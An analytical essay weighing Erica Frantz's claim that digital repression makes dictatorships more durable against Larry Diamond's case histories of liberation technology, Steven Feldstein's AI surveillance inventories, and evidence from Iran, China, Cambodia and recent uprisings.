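# Does Digital Technology Strengthen Dictators? Erica Frantz's Thesis Compared with Diamond, Feldstein and the Skeptics

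## The dispute, and Larry Diamond's case histories of "liberation technology"

Erica Frantz is a political scientist at Michigan State University who studies dictatorships and how democracies decay into them. Her speaker biography, Campus Compact's *Erica Frantz*, lists eight books, including *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), written with Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright (2020) set out her thesis about technology in *The Digital Dictators*, published in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that digital tools, which many people once expected to weaken dictators, now do more to help rulers detect and head off opposition than to help citizens organise it. They wrote that dictatorships that rely heavily on these tools face less protest and last longer.

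Other scholars interpret the same years differently. Larry Diamond of Stanford University popularised the phrase "liberation technology" in 2010 and collected cases in which citizens used phones and websites against their rulers. Steven Feldstein has traced which governments acquire AI for surveillance and how they use it. A looser group of skeptics, many of whom study single countries closely, stress how often digital control fails or has drawbacks for the ruler. There is less research on the subject than the public debate suggests. According to *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (2023), an article in *Government and Opposition*, scholars have studied the effect of digital technology on authoritarian rule far less than its effect on democracy.

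An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. The term covers military juntas, one-party states and governments that rig elections. A regime is the group and the rules that govern a country, and it can outlast any one leader, as the Soviet regime outlasted Stalin. Digital repression is a state's use of digital tools to monitor, censor, manipulate or punish people in order to keep political control. Examples include blocking websites, paying online propagandists and shutting down the internet completely.

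Communication matters to dictators because people deciding whether to protest need to know what others will do. Police can arrest a hundred demonstrators far more easily than a hundred thousand, so a person who dislikes the ruler has good reason to stay at home unless many others go out, and nobody can see in advance whether they will. Social scientists call this a coordination problem. The sociologist Mark Granovetter expressed it in numbers, using riots as his example, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose that, of 100 people in a square, one will start alone, another will join once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to somebody who needs 99 companions. All 100 end up taking part. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the first protester remains alone, although opinion in the square has hardly changed.

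Easy communication can move such a crowd to act, because it lets people learn how many others are angry and where they plan to meet. But the police can use the same messages to learn where to wait, and a government that controls the network can read the messages or cut them off.

### Diamond's essay of 2010

Diamond (2010), in *Liberation Technology*, defined his subject as any information and communication technology "that can expand political, social, and economic freedom". In practice he meant computers, mobile phones, the internet and services such as Facebook and Twitter. He thought they suited grassroots politics better than radio or television did because they are decentralised, fast and two-way. Since the definition requires only that a technology *can* expand freedom, it includes networks with many censors and informers.

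Diamond's cases show citizens using the technology for different purposes. Malaysia is his example of a wider public sphere, meaning more room for news and debate outside the state's control. The ruling coalition, Barisan Nasional, dominated print and broadcasting but left the internet relatively free. In November 1999 two journalists, Steven Gan and Premesh Chandran, spent about $9,000 of their own money to start an online newspaper, Malaysiakini. It became known almost at once for exposing an establishment newspaper that had digitally cropped the jailed opposition leader, Anwar Ibrahim, out of a group photograph. Internet access grew from 15 percent of the population in 2000 to 66 percent in 2009, and by July 2008 Malaysiakini was the country's most visited news site, with about 2.5 million visitors a month. In March 2008 the coalition had its worst election in half a century and lost its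 two-thirds majority in parliament.

Diamond thought Malaysia might be nearing a democratic breakthrough, and he expected that if one came, it would be mainly because the opposition held together and the regime blundered. Later events fit this view. Barisan Nasional lost power in May 2018, for the first time since independence, after a vast corruption scandal around the state fund 1MDB and after a former prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, had joined forces with the opposition. The new government collapsed in 2020, and the old ruling party soon held the premiership again. After the November 2022 election, Barisan Nasional joined a government led by Anwar Ibrahim as a junior partner. Malaysiakini surely helped inform voters, but Diamond himself found its influence hard to separate from the growth of a younger, better-educated electorate.

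Diamond opens with a story about the exposure of abuses. In March 2003 police in Guangzhou, in southern China, stopped Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old migrant who could not produce his residence permit. They sent him to a detention centre, and he died three days later. Officials recorded a heart attack, but an autopsy his parents authorised showed that he had been savagely beaten. A liberal newspaper, *Southern Metropolis Daily*, published the findings on 25 April. Websites across the country copied the report, people expressed anger in chat rooms, and other migrants posted their own accounts of detention. People also petitioned the legislature online to review the rules. By the end of June a court had convicted twelve people, and the government had announced that it would close more than eight hundred such detention centres.

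A printed newspaper did the first and most dangerous part of that work. The internet then spread a local scandal nationwide before officials could contain it, and let scattered victims find out how many others there were. But local officials later jailed the paper's editor, Cheng Yizhong. He was released without charge but still lost his job. The authorities also closed the website of Xu Zhiyong, the lawyer who defended him, and arrested Xu in 2009. In 2023 a court sentenced Xu to 14 years in prison for subversion.

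Diamond's first example of mobilisation is from Manila. In January 2001, Filipinos who wanted President Joseph Estrada gone forwarded text messages to one another, and within four days the crowd at a historic protest site grew from tens of thousands to more than a million. The case clearly illustrates how texting can help protesters overcome the coordination problem, but it is weak evidence about dictatorships, because Filipinos had freely elected Estrada in 1998 and he left office only after the heads of the armed forces had deserted him.

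Ukraine in 2004 is a more relevant case because Diamond classed its government as electoral authoritarian, meaning an autocracy that holds unfair elections. An internet newspaper, *Ukrainska Pravda*, reported the attempt to steal the presidential election. Activists used discussion boards to document fraud, and text messages helped bring hundreds of thousands of people to Kyiv's Independence Square in freezing weather. The protests forced a new runoff, which the opposition won. The gain was fragile, and the issue of the *Journal of Democracy* that carried Diamond's essay also carried two articles under the heading "Ukraine: Democracy in Danger?"

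### The race between democrats and autocrats

Diamond was more cautious about technology than people who remember only his essay's title tend to think. He wrote that "both perspectives have merit" in the debate between optimists and pessimists about China. He also reminded enthusiasts that the printing press had served the centralised state as well as the Reformation, and that the Victorians had expected the telegraph to bring peace.

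Diamond wrote that China had 50,000 internet police, who usually removed "harmful content" within 24 to 48 hours, and that the state paid a quarter of a million people to post in its favour. But he believed there was too much online talk for any state to monitor in full, and he also pointed to the ingenuity of users. When the authorities suppressed Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform that some 300 intellectuals and activists had signed, more than 5,000 other Chinese citizens added their names within a month.

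So Diamond described a race between citizens looking for ways around censorship and dictatorships extending it. The dictatorships used equipment from Western companies such as Nokia-Siemens and shared techniques with one another. More than three dozen states already filtered the internet or denied people access altogether. Diamond wanted democracies to subsidise circumvention tools, improve encryption and ban the export of filtering and surveillance equipment to repressive governments. He thought people, organisations and governments would decide the outcome, not technology.

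That conclusion is hard to dispute, which is something of a weakness. If organisation and strategy decide the result, the argument fits either a victory or a defeat for protesters, and the reader still does not know how much the phones contributed.

### Iran, from 2009 to 2026

Diamond did make a firm prediction about one country, Iran. In June 2009 the Iranian authorities declared President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad re-elected with 62 percent of the vote. Supporters of his rival, Mir Hosein Musavi, spread accounts of fraud through Twitter, Facebook, text messages and Persian-language networks, and called rallies that apparently drew as many as two to three million people. A 37-second video of the death of a young woman, Neda Agha-Soltan, spread worldwide. The government slowed the internet to a crawl, tortured dissidents for their email passwords and stayed in power. Diamond granted that digital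 technology "could not stop bullets and clubs", but wrote that the internet had given Iranians the awareness and the capacity to mobilise that would "eventually bring down autocracy in Iran".

By December 2026 it had not. Iranians protested in large numbers in 2017, 2019 and 2022, and security forces put down each wave. During the November 2019 crackdown, the government cut off nearly all internet access for about a week. The shutdown of January 2026, also during nationwide protests, went further. UN News (2026) described a near-total blackout that left citizens and journalists with few ways to share information. *Iran's Two-Wave Internet Blackout* (2026), by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, dates its start to 8 January and puts its length at about 20 days.

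A second blackout began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. It lasted 88 days. Sharifi (2026) reported in *After 88 Days Offline, Iran's Digital Blackout Ends, But Restrictions Persist* that people came back to the same heavily censored network as before. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly survey of online freedom, calls a shutdown in Iran the longest nationwide one in the survey's history. The authorities also rebuilt the country's internet services so that only a privileged few could reach global platforms. Iran's already low score in the survey fell from 13 to 9 out of 100, according to Radio Farda's Persian-language report *فریدام هاوس* (2026).

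The strikes of 28 February killed Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader since 1989. His son Mojtaba succeeded him a week later and then stayed out of sight, even at his father's main funeral ceremonies, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). At the end of August, *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (Al-Shalchi and Myre, 2026) found that the regime had taken a harder line instead of collapsing. In November, *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026) cited a rights group's count of at least 121 death sentences for people arrested over the January protests. The hangings continued that month, according to *Iran executes two more men in case tied to January protests* (Al-Monitor, 2026).

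Diamond gave no date, so no event can strictly refute "eventually". But he said the timing would depend on how freely and securely Iranians could communicate online, and in 2026 the state removed that freedom when it mattered most. The capacity to mobilise looks real, given how often Iranians have filled the streets, but it has yet to overcome security forces that stay loyal and are willing to shoot. The state's control is also incomplete. By September the authorities had restored access to its level before the latest restrictions, and Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета* ("Iran's authorities criticise internet blocking") quoted the first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, who complained that filtering had driven so many people to circumvention software that it weakened the state's control over security.

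### The Arab uprisings and the turn to pessimism

Six months after Diamond's essay appeared, protests that had begun in a provincial Tunisian town in December 2010 drove President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali from the country on 14 January 2011. Egypt's President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Egyptian activists had announced the first day of demonstrations on a Facebook page in memory of Khaled Said, a young man whom police had beaten to death. Some of the organisers came from a youth movement that grew out of the strike of April 2008, which Diamond had listed among his examples. Journalists wrote of a "Facebook revolution", and hopes for liberation technology reached their peak.

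Yet the Egyptian case was ambiguous even then. The government cut off the internet for about five days starting in late January, and the crowds grew anyway. When Mubarak fell, the army took over. A coup in 2013 returned Egypt to military-backed rule, and civil wars broke out in Libya, Syria and Yemen. Tunisia became a democracy and stayed one until its elected president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament in 2021 and began to rule by decree.

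Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born writer, had published the best-known attack on the optimists in the same weeks that Ben Ali fell. In *The Net Delusion* (2011) he called their error "cyber-utopianism," a belief that online communication is inherently emancipating, together with a refusal to look at how authoritarian governments could use it. He argued that governments were learning to censor selectively, flood the web with propaganda and mine social networks for the names of dissidents and their friends. Most people went online for entertainment, which might leave them more content with their rulers. He also thought the story of Twitter's role in Iran's 2009 protests had come mostly from the West, and reported that Al Jazeera's fact-checkers could confirm only sixty active accounts in Tehran at the time.

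Much of this overlaps with what Diamond had said about China. The two disagreed about whether the technology helped citizens or governments more, and about policy. Diamond urged Western governments to promote internet freedom, whereas Morozov warned that loud American support made bloggers look like foreign agents and prompted dictators to take the internet more seriously. Mubarak's fall made Morozov's book look badly timed, but its argument held up better over the following decade.

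Diamond's view changed too. In January 2019 the *Journal of Democracy* ran four articles on digital repression, including one by Feldstein, and Diamond wrote the overview, *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*. He argued that social media, once hailed as a force for liberation, had come to look like a major threat to freedom and stable democracy. He blamed the platforms' business model for invasions of privacy, partisan echo chambers and the spread of disinformation. Authoritarian governments, meanwhile, were benefiting from advances in AI, and he thought China's surveillance projects could develop into a "postmodern totalitarianism".

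Several of these worries, including echo chambers, already appear in the 2010 essay. AI changed the weight Diamond gave them, plausibly because it undermined one of his reasons for hope about China. In 2010 that hope rested partly on the claim that there was too much online communication for the state to watch. The claim depended on the limited number of human censors, and software can sort messages and faces without them. His later writing kept to the darker view of the world. The title of Diamond (2020), *Breaking Out of the Democratic Slump*, presupposes a general decline of democracy.

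### What chosen cases can show

Diamond wrote that liberation technology had been "instrumental" in virtually every mass turnout for democracy or reform since Manila. Even if this is true, it does not show whether the technology made such turnouts more likely, or more likely to succeed. If ten of 100 protest movements that rely on mobile phones bring down a dictator, and so do ten of 100 that do not, phones have made no difference to their success. But a historian who collects successes will still find ten vivid stories in which text messages preceded victory.

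Diamond's cases include failures, such as Iran and Burma, where the army crushed protests led by monks in 2007. But in all of them, a crowd or a public outcry formed and people noticed the technology. If police read organisers' messages and detain them the night before a protest, and it never takes place, there is no case to write up. If digital repression works mainly by prevention, a collection like this will miss most of its effect. Case histories can still show how a mechanism operates, and Diamond's do that well for Malaysia and Ukraine.

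Nepal's protests of September 2025 closely fit the idea of liberation technology, but it would be the same mistake to count them as evidence that online organising brings down autocrats. Nepal was an electoral democracy, though an unstable one, and its voters and parties had changed its governments repeatedly. The protests began after the government suspended 26 social media and messaging platforms (UN News). Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and the display of wealth by politicians' children. Police killed 19 people on the first day. The government lifted the ban that night, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day. Activists then debated his replacement on Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players, and favoured a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, who took office within the week.

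Madagascar, a few weeks later, is a borderline case. President Andry Rajoelina had won re-election in 2023 in a vote that most opposition candidates boycotted. In late September 2025, young people began protesting over water and power cuts, organising largely through social media, and security forces responded with lethal force. The balance shifted on 11 October, when an elite army unit sided with the demonstrators. Rajoelina fled, and within a week the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, was president at the head of a military government.

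These two cases, compared with Iran, where the security forces held firm, suggest that how security forces acted mattered more than the state of the network. Three cases cannot establish that either. A test would also need to include quiet years and dictatorships where nobody protested, which is why Frantz and her co-authors turned to statistics on autocracies across the world.

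## Frantz's thesis and the cross-national statistics behind it

*The Digital Dictators* starts from a change in how dictators fall. Coups brought down about a third of the 198 autocratic regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, and protests about 16 percent. Of the 44 that fell between 2000 and 2017, protests brought down ten, or 23 percent, and coups only about 9 percent. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues concluded that mass protests had replaced coups as the main danger to dictators. By their count, elections brought down more regimes than either, removing 19, but they pointed out that many of those elections followed mass protests. Coups have continued since then. In August 2023, Gabon's government cut off the internet on election night, and four days later soldiers removed President Ali Bongo.

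The essay next argues that digital tools make it easier for rulers to prevent the crowds that threaten them. Software can search messages and camera footage for likely organisers, so that police can arrest them early. In Xinjiang, the western Chinese region where the state has detained more than a million Uyghurs, neighbourhood gates with facial recognition control who may pass. Automated censorship can remove posts almost at once, as it did in mainland China during Hong Kong's protests of 2019. Rulers can also use digital tools to learn things that frightened citizens and officials keep from them. China's censors leave many complaints about local corruption online because the complaints show which officials are performing badly, and online polls give some idea of public opinion. A government whose agencies share data can also reward loyalty by deciding person by person who gets services,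 from bus passes to jobs.

A dictator can also buy all this. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees in 1989 and, by some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million people. Few dictatorships have managed anything on that scale. The essay gives a ratio of one security employee or informant to every 40 citizens in North Korea, but one to 5,090 in Saddam Hussein's Iraq and one to 10,000 in Chad under Hissène Habré. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues argued that a government like Habré's could now import the equipment and train a small staff, since "no one has to pay a software program to monitor people's text messages". People still have to make the arrests, though, and Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that they can shirk or disobey.

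The conclusion is that dictatorships now last longer. The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and has lasted nearly 25 years since. Diamond had left open whether citizens or autocrats would win the race between them. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues also expected the race to continue, and thought democracies would adapt better in the long term, but they wrote that AI and other new technologies had "indisputably strengthened the grip of authoritarian regimes".

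### China's social credit system

Later research undermines one of the essay's main examples, that the Chinese authorities use AI to turn tax returns, purchases and medical records into "social credit scores", which are used to punish critics and reward the loyal. *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (Drinhausen and Brussee, 2021) found no unified score and no plan for one. The system consists mostly of files and blacklists that track whether companies and people obey existing laws. Companies account for 73 percent of the mentions of target groups in the official documents, and individuals for 10 percent. The system is also the least digitised of China's monitoring schemes and relies heavily on human investigators. In 2019 the national planning agency told local governments that they could use points to reward people but not to punish them, according to The China Story's *Is China's Social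 Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, and most local experiments ended over the next few years.

Some of the essay's account holds up. At least ten million Chinese citizens are on a blacklist, and some of them cannot travel by plane or high-speed train. Some cities did score their residents, but only 19 of roughly 330 had such a system. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, describes a city of a million people where rules from 2019 gave every adult 1,000 points and added or subtracted points under 389 headings. Two thirds of the political offences that immediately lowered a person's grade involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. But neighbourhood committee staff reported much of the everyday conduct in this city.

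The mistake only slightly weakens the wider thesis, because China conducts its political surveillance through other security systems. Drinhausen and Brussee found that those systems had advanced faster and with fewer limits.

### How the statistical study works

The numbers behind the essay come from a working paper that the same three authors published a month later with the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), a Swedish research institute that asks country specialists to rate political conditions. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) combines six of these ratings into one index. The specialists judged how much each government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, how often it shuts down or filters the internet, and how widely people use state-controlled social media platforms.

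Social scientists call such data expert-coded because the scores are judgements, not counts of events. The six ratings rise and fall together very closely, which may mean that they measure a single trait, or that specialists with a poor general opinion of a government mark it down on everything. The index correlates only weakly with three independent datasets on shutdowns and filtering (0.17 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), and those datasets hardly agree with one another either. Frantz and colleagues suggested that the shutdown data include many local events, such as those in Kashmir, whereas V-Dem's specialists probably think of the capital and the main cities.

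The sample covers dictatorships from 2001 to 2017, with one observation per regime per year. The study lags the index by a year, so it compares the score for 2010, for example, with what happened in 2011. Tunisia's score dropped sharply in 2011 because Ben Ali had gone, and without the lag, that low score might be mistaken for a cause of his fall. The lag cannot remove hindsight from the specialists' ratings, however. The ratings first appeared as a dataset in 2019, so people who scored the early 2000s already knew which regimes had fallen.

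The study also adjusts for "digital capacity", which is whether a state has the staff and equipment to filter the internet, shut it down, regulate content and defend its networks, whether or not it uses them for repression. Competent governments may both censor well and last long, so without this adjustment the study could attribute to censorship an effect of competence.

Much depends on whether the authors use a pooled or a within-regime comparison. A pooled comparison tests whether regimes that use a lot of digital repression fall less often than regimes that use little. Suppose an oil-rich monarchy always censors heavily and survives, while a poor military junta censors lightly and soon falls. In a pooled comparison, some of the difference will appear to be an effect of censorship, although oil money may explain all of it. A within-regime comparison tests whether the monarchy was safer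 in the years when it censored more. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between countries, such as oil.

### Protest and violence

The protest results, which come mainly from within-regime comparisons, are the best support for Frantz's thesis. In a given year, a regime in the sample had a 58 percent chance of facing at least one anti-government protest of 50 or more people. A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered that chance by 4 to 6 percentage points. Frantz and colleagues found a decrease in every model they tried, but its size varied much more, with some estimates as high as 35 points. Several estimates were not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so chance could plausibly have produced them. On the main estimate, a dictator who increases digital repression by a full unit still has a better than even chance of facing a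 protest that year.

Frantz and her coauthors use Cambodia as an example. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, thousands of people demonstrated against Hun Sen's government. One internet provider temporarily blocked Facebook that August, and in December the authorities in Siem Reap province closed more than 40 internet cafés. In 2014 the government announced a "Cyber War Team" to watch for opposition online, and in 2015 it passed a law giving itself broad control over telecommunications. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017.

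The order of events makes this a poor example. According to the working paper, the movement began to fade by July 2014, before the Cyber War Team existed and more than a year before the telecommunications law. Both measures also came after security forces shot dead at least four people at a garment workers' protest in January 2014, and after the main opposition party made a deal with Hun Sen that July and ended its boycott of parliament. The Supreme Court dissolved that party in November 2017. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues wrote only that the protests fizzled out "partly" because of the digital measures, but even that is hard to establish from this sequence.

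Frantz and colleagues' other main finding is that when a regime's digital repression rose from one year to the next, its high-intensity repression, meaning open state violence such as torture and political killing, tended to rise as well, even though a ruler who can watch people and block their messages might need less violence. Increases in digital repression also helped predict later increases in violence, but increases in violence did not predict later digital repression. The result also appeared with measures of violence drawn from reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, which makes it less likely that V-Dem's specialists produced it by simply marking a government down on both counts.

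Kendall-Taylor and colleagues explain the finding by arguing that surveillance helps the police identify whom to seize. Egypt's government, for instance, reportedly put spying software on dissidents' phones, and the information led to the arrest of at least 33 opposition figures. This explanation is plausible, but the V-Dem measure records how much a government tortures and kills, not how carefully it chooses its victims. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the essay's opening argument that people who assume the state is watching change their behaviour without any need for physical repression.

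### Survival

In an average year, a regime in the sample had a 3.7 percent risk of collapse. In the main pooled comparison, a one-unit higher digital repression score went with a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower. A regime that faces a 3.7 percent risk every year has about a 69 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.963¹⁰), compared with about 78 percent (0.976¹⁰) at a yearly risk of 2.4 percent. If digital repression caused the difference, about nine more dictatorships out of every 100 would still be in power after a decade.

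But the estimate rests on only 35 collapses. Within its margin of error, the true value could be anything from almost nothing to about 2.4 points, which would put ten-year survival between 69 and 88 percent. When Frantz and colleagues repeated the pooled comparison with more conventional statistical methods, the result was no longer significant, and they advised caution about it. In their appendix, they mark the main estimate as significant in a table but describe it as insignificant in the text beside it.

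The within-regime estimate was a reduction of about 0.4 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. This is only weak evidence that there is no effect. A regime can collapse only once, most never did in these years, and less than a fifth of the variation in the index comes from changes within regimes, so a true effect of one point could easily go undetected.

Whether a state was able to filter the internet (its digital capacity) predicted its survival more consistently than whether it actually did so (digital repression). Regimes with more digital capacity had a significantly lower risk of collapse in both main models and in the simplest conventional one. The most likely reason is that capable states last longer, and skilled computer staff are one sign of a capable state.

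The protest result also suggests a small effect on survival. A drop of five points from 58 is a reduction of about 9 percent. Protests caused 23 percent of recent collapses, so if those collapses became rarer in the same proportion, the total risk would fall by about 2 percent, from 3.7 percent a year to slightly over 3.6. Digital repression may prevent large protests more effectively than small ones, and many of the elections that removed dictators also followed protests, so the true reduction could be several times larger, though still far below 1.3 points.

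### "Far more durable"

Frantz and her colleagues have made public claims much stronger than these results. The abstract of their working paper called the finding on durability "both relatively small and statistically insignificant". In the magazine, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues wrote that digital autocracies had "grown far more durable" than earlier dictatorships and than those that use less technology. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor went further in a chapter of *Digital Repression* (Ogden and Hagen, 2023), writing that their research shows digital repression "is making authoritarian regimes more durable" and citing the working paper. 3ie's *Digital technology for democracy* (2023), a brief for the American aid agency USAID, states the claim as fact, citing Frantz.

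The essay supports its wording with two simpler comparisons. One is the rise in the typical length of rule from ten years to nearly 25. But other things besides technology had changed by around 2000. The Cold War had ended, coups had become rarer, and many weak dictatorships had already gone. The last change can raise the figure without making any regime stronger. If two of ten dictatorships have ruled for 40 years and the other eight for two years, the average is just under ten years. If those eight then become democracies, the average rises to 40. Several regimes in the sample are similarly long-lived. China's dates from 1949, Saudi Arabia's from 1927 and Oman's, according to the dataset, from 1741.

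The other comparison is between regimes that fell and regimes that survived. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had significantly higher average levels of digital repression. In the working paper's ranking of 89 regimes, 15 of the 20 lowest scorers had fallen by 2017, against three of the 20 highest. But six of those 15, including the governments of Mexico, Peru and Serbia, fell in 2000, when few people in most countries were online and there was little for a dictator to censor. Digital repression increased almost everywhere afterwards, which raised the averages of the regimes that survived. A low score may therefore be a result of a regime's early fall rather than a cause of it. The statistical models remove this problem by adjusting for the year, and in them the survival advantage linked to digital repression is small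 and uncertain.

### High scorers that fell

Ben Ali's Tunisia has the third-highest average score in the ranking, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan and well ahead of China, which ranks eighth. Yet it was the first regime to fall in the Arab uprisings. Mubarak's Egypt, the second to fall, ranks 20th.

Three more of the top 20 have fallen since the sample ended. In Sudan, which ranks 11th, protests over the price of bread began in December 2018, and the government blocked the main social media platforms. Demonstrators still organised and eventually camped outside the army's headquarters in Khartoum. The army removed President Omar al-Bashir on 11 April 2019. In Bangladesh, which ranks 14th, students were protesting in July 2024 against a quota system for government jobs. Sheikh Hasina's government imposed a near-total internet shutdown while security forces killed hundreds of people. The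 protests grew into a movement to remove her, the army refused to fire on the crowds, and she fled to India on 5 August. In Syria, which ranks 19th, armed rebels rather than protesters ended Bashar al-Assad's rule. They launched an offensive in late November 2024, his army collapsed, and they took Damascus on 8 December.

In all three countries, as in Madagascar, the ruler fell once the army stopped defending the government. These cases do not refute Frantz, who claims only that digital repression improves a ruler's odds of staying in power. Of the 20 highest scorers, 17 were still in power at the end of 2017, counting Myanmar's army as the ruler there throughout. At the sample's average risk, about four of the 17 would have fallen by the end of 2024, and three did. Only five of the 20 lowest scorers were still in power at the end of 2017, and two of them fell over the same period. Armenia's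 government fell to protests in 2018, and Botswana's ruling party lost an election in 2024. Belarus, another low scorer, survived enormous protests in 2020. The results slightly favour Frantz, but there are far too few cases to tell a real advantage from luck.

The index and the sample have little to do with AI, although Kendall-Taylor and colleagues called AI surveillance the most significant development in digital authoritarianism. None of the six ratings covers facial recognition, camera networks or predictive policing, and the data stop in 2017, when few governments outside China used such systems on a large scale. Most of the evidence about who has acquired them since, and why, comes from Steven Feldstein.

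## Steven Feldstein's inventories of AI surveillance and his fieldwork

Feldstein directs the Democracy, Conflict and Governance Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. His newest book is about war, and he discussed it with Hendrix (2026) in *Steve Feldstein on Bytes, Bullets, Blood and Borders*. Much of his earlier work is about AI surveillance, meaning monitoring in which software does the recognising or sorting.

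Feldstein (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, gave three reasons why AI appeals to autocrats. First, it eases the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting the officials and police who act for a ruler to do what he wants. A secret police force strong enough to crush the opposition may also be strong enough to seize power, and a ruler who automates part of its work depends on it less. Second, AI costs less than paying people to follow and eavesdrop on others. Third, it works particularly well against challengers outside the regime, such as protest movements, rather than rivals in the palace or the officer corps.

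The point about outside challengers fits the decline of coups and the growing danger from protest that Kendall-Taylor and colleagues described. The point about loyalty is weaker, because cameras can replace some informers but cannot disperse a crowd. In Sudan and Bangladesh, the ruler fell when the army would no longer disperse crowds for him. A ruler could also turn the software on his own staff. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, forecasts that autocrats will use it to root out officials who delay orders, leak or refuse to cooperate.

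### The index of 2019

In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) tried to establish which governments had AI surveillance systems. One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public sources on 176 countries, mostly from 2017 to 2019. They looked for facial recognition, "smart policing" software that analyses data to identify suspects or predict crime, and "safe city" platforms that connect cameras and sensors across a city to a command centre. They recorded only whether a country had each kind of system, because too little was known to score how heavily governments used them. They also did not separate lawful from unlawful use.

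At least 75 of the 176 countries had one or more of these systems. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, with Huawei alone supplying at least 50, and American companies supplied 32. Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51 percent of advanced democracies, 37 percent of closed autocracies and 41 percent of the countries in between. He concluded that a country's type of government is a poor predictor of whether it will adopt the technology.

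Military spending seemed a better guide. Forty of the 50 biggest spenders were on the list, compared with 35 of the other 126 countries, or 28 percent. Feldstein reasoned that governments that invest heavily in security will want the latest tools. But he ranked countries by total spending, so big, rich countries tend to rank high, and they also have more cities where a researcher might find a system.

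None of these figures measures repression. France is on the list because Marseille planned a network of about a thousand "intelligent" cameras, just as China is on it because of Xinjiang. Feldstein called the technology "value neutral" and thought a country's human rights record, courts and rule of law largely determine whether its government abuses it. Openness may also explain part of the gap between 51 and 37 percent, because journalists can find and publish surveillance contracts more easily in a democracy. Feldstein left out several countries, including Belarus, Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan, because he had only circumstantial evidence about them. Turkmenistan has the second-highest digital repression score in the ranking by Frantz and colleagues.

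### Corrections and a second count

*Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, an article in the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, found that the index missed a great deal of AI surveillance and included cases that did not belong. The Chinese manufacturer Hikvision was selling AI cameras in virtually every country, and an American web shop even stocked the facial recognition model that Hikvision used in Xinjiang. Some of the index's sources, including two case studies from 2009, described ordinary cameras, and a Canadian source was about shopping malls, not the government, testing facial recognition. IPVM trusted the ranking of companies least, since Huawei and IBM may have ranked high mainly because they documented their projects better than their competitors did.

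Feldstein removed the mall and the ordinary cameras. He replied that he wanted to record large-scale government use, such as a thousand linked facial recognition cameras in a capital city, and that he learned little from a police department with a few standalone cameras. The distinction is sensible, but the published index set no minimum scale. The index is best read as a list of countries where public documents describe a government system, with an unknown number of countries missing.

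In 2022, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* raised the count to 97 countries, 52 of them liberal or electoral democracies. Some of the increase may come from a wider definition, because Feldstein now included social media monitoring as a fourth kind of system. He put the number of countries using Chinese surveillance technology at more than 80.

He also questioned how well the systems worked. The Pakistani city of Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and over the next several years crime in the surrounding province stayed level or rose. People he interviewed in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater". Cameras that fail to reduce theft might still frighten protesters, so this evidence bears only indirectly on political control. But Feldstein quoted the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who called rigorous evidence on the effects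 of Chinese surveillance platforms outside China "thin to nonexistent".

### Xinjiang

The effects are easier to see inside China. The authorities in Xinjiang combined facial recognition, checkpoints, DNA collection and monitoring of phones and social media. Feldstein wrote that Huawei, Dahua and other firms had also worked with the government on software meant to read emotions and identify Uyghurs by their faces. He regarded Xinjiang as an extreme case.

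A leaked Chinese government bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, shows how the sorting worked. In one week of June 2017, a police data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for internment, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

In Xinjiang, at least, AI surveillance came with a huge expansion of the police. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs that the region advertised in the year to the summer of 2017. This hiring is evidence against Feldstein's arguments that AI surveillance costs less and makes rulers less dependent on the security forces. Those arguments may hold better for a state that only wants to watch people than for one that intends to lock them up.

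### The dictator's digital dilemma

In *The Rise of Digital Repression*, Feldstein (2021) used field research in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia to study why governments choose one tool over another, which an inventory cannot explain. The book distinguishes five techniques: surveillance, censorship, disinformation and other manipulation, internet shutdowns, and the persecution of individuals for what they do online. Reviewing the book, the political scientist Rød praised the case studies but noted that they came from volatile political settings, and wondered how digital repression works in stable autocracies. The fieldwork is therefore limited as evidence about Frantz's thesis, which is largely about stability.

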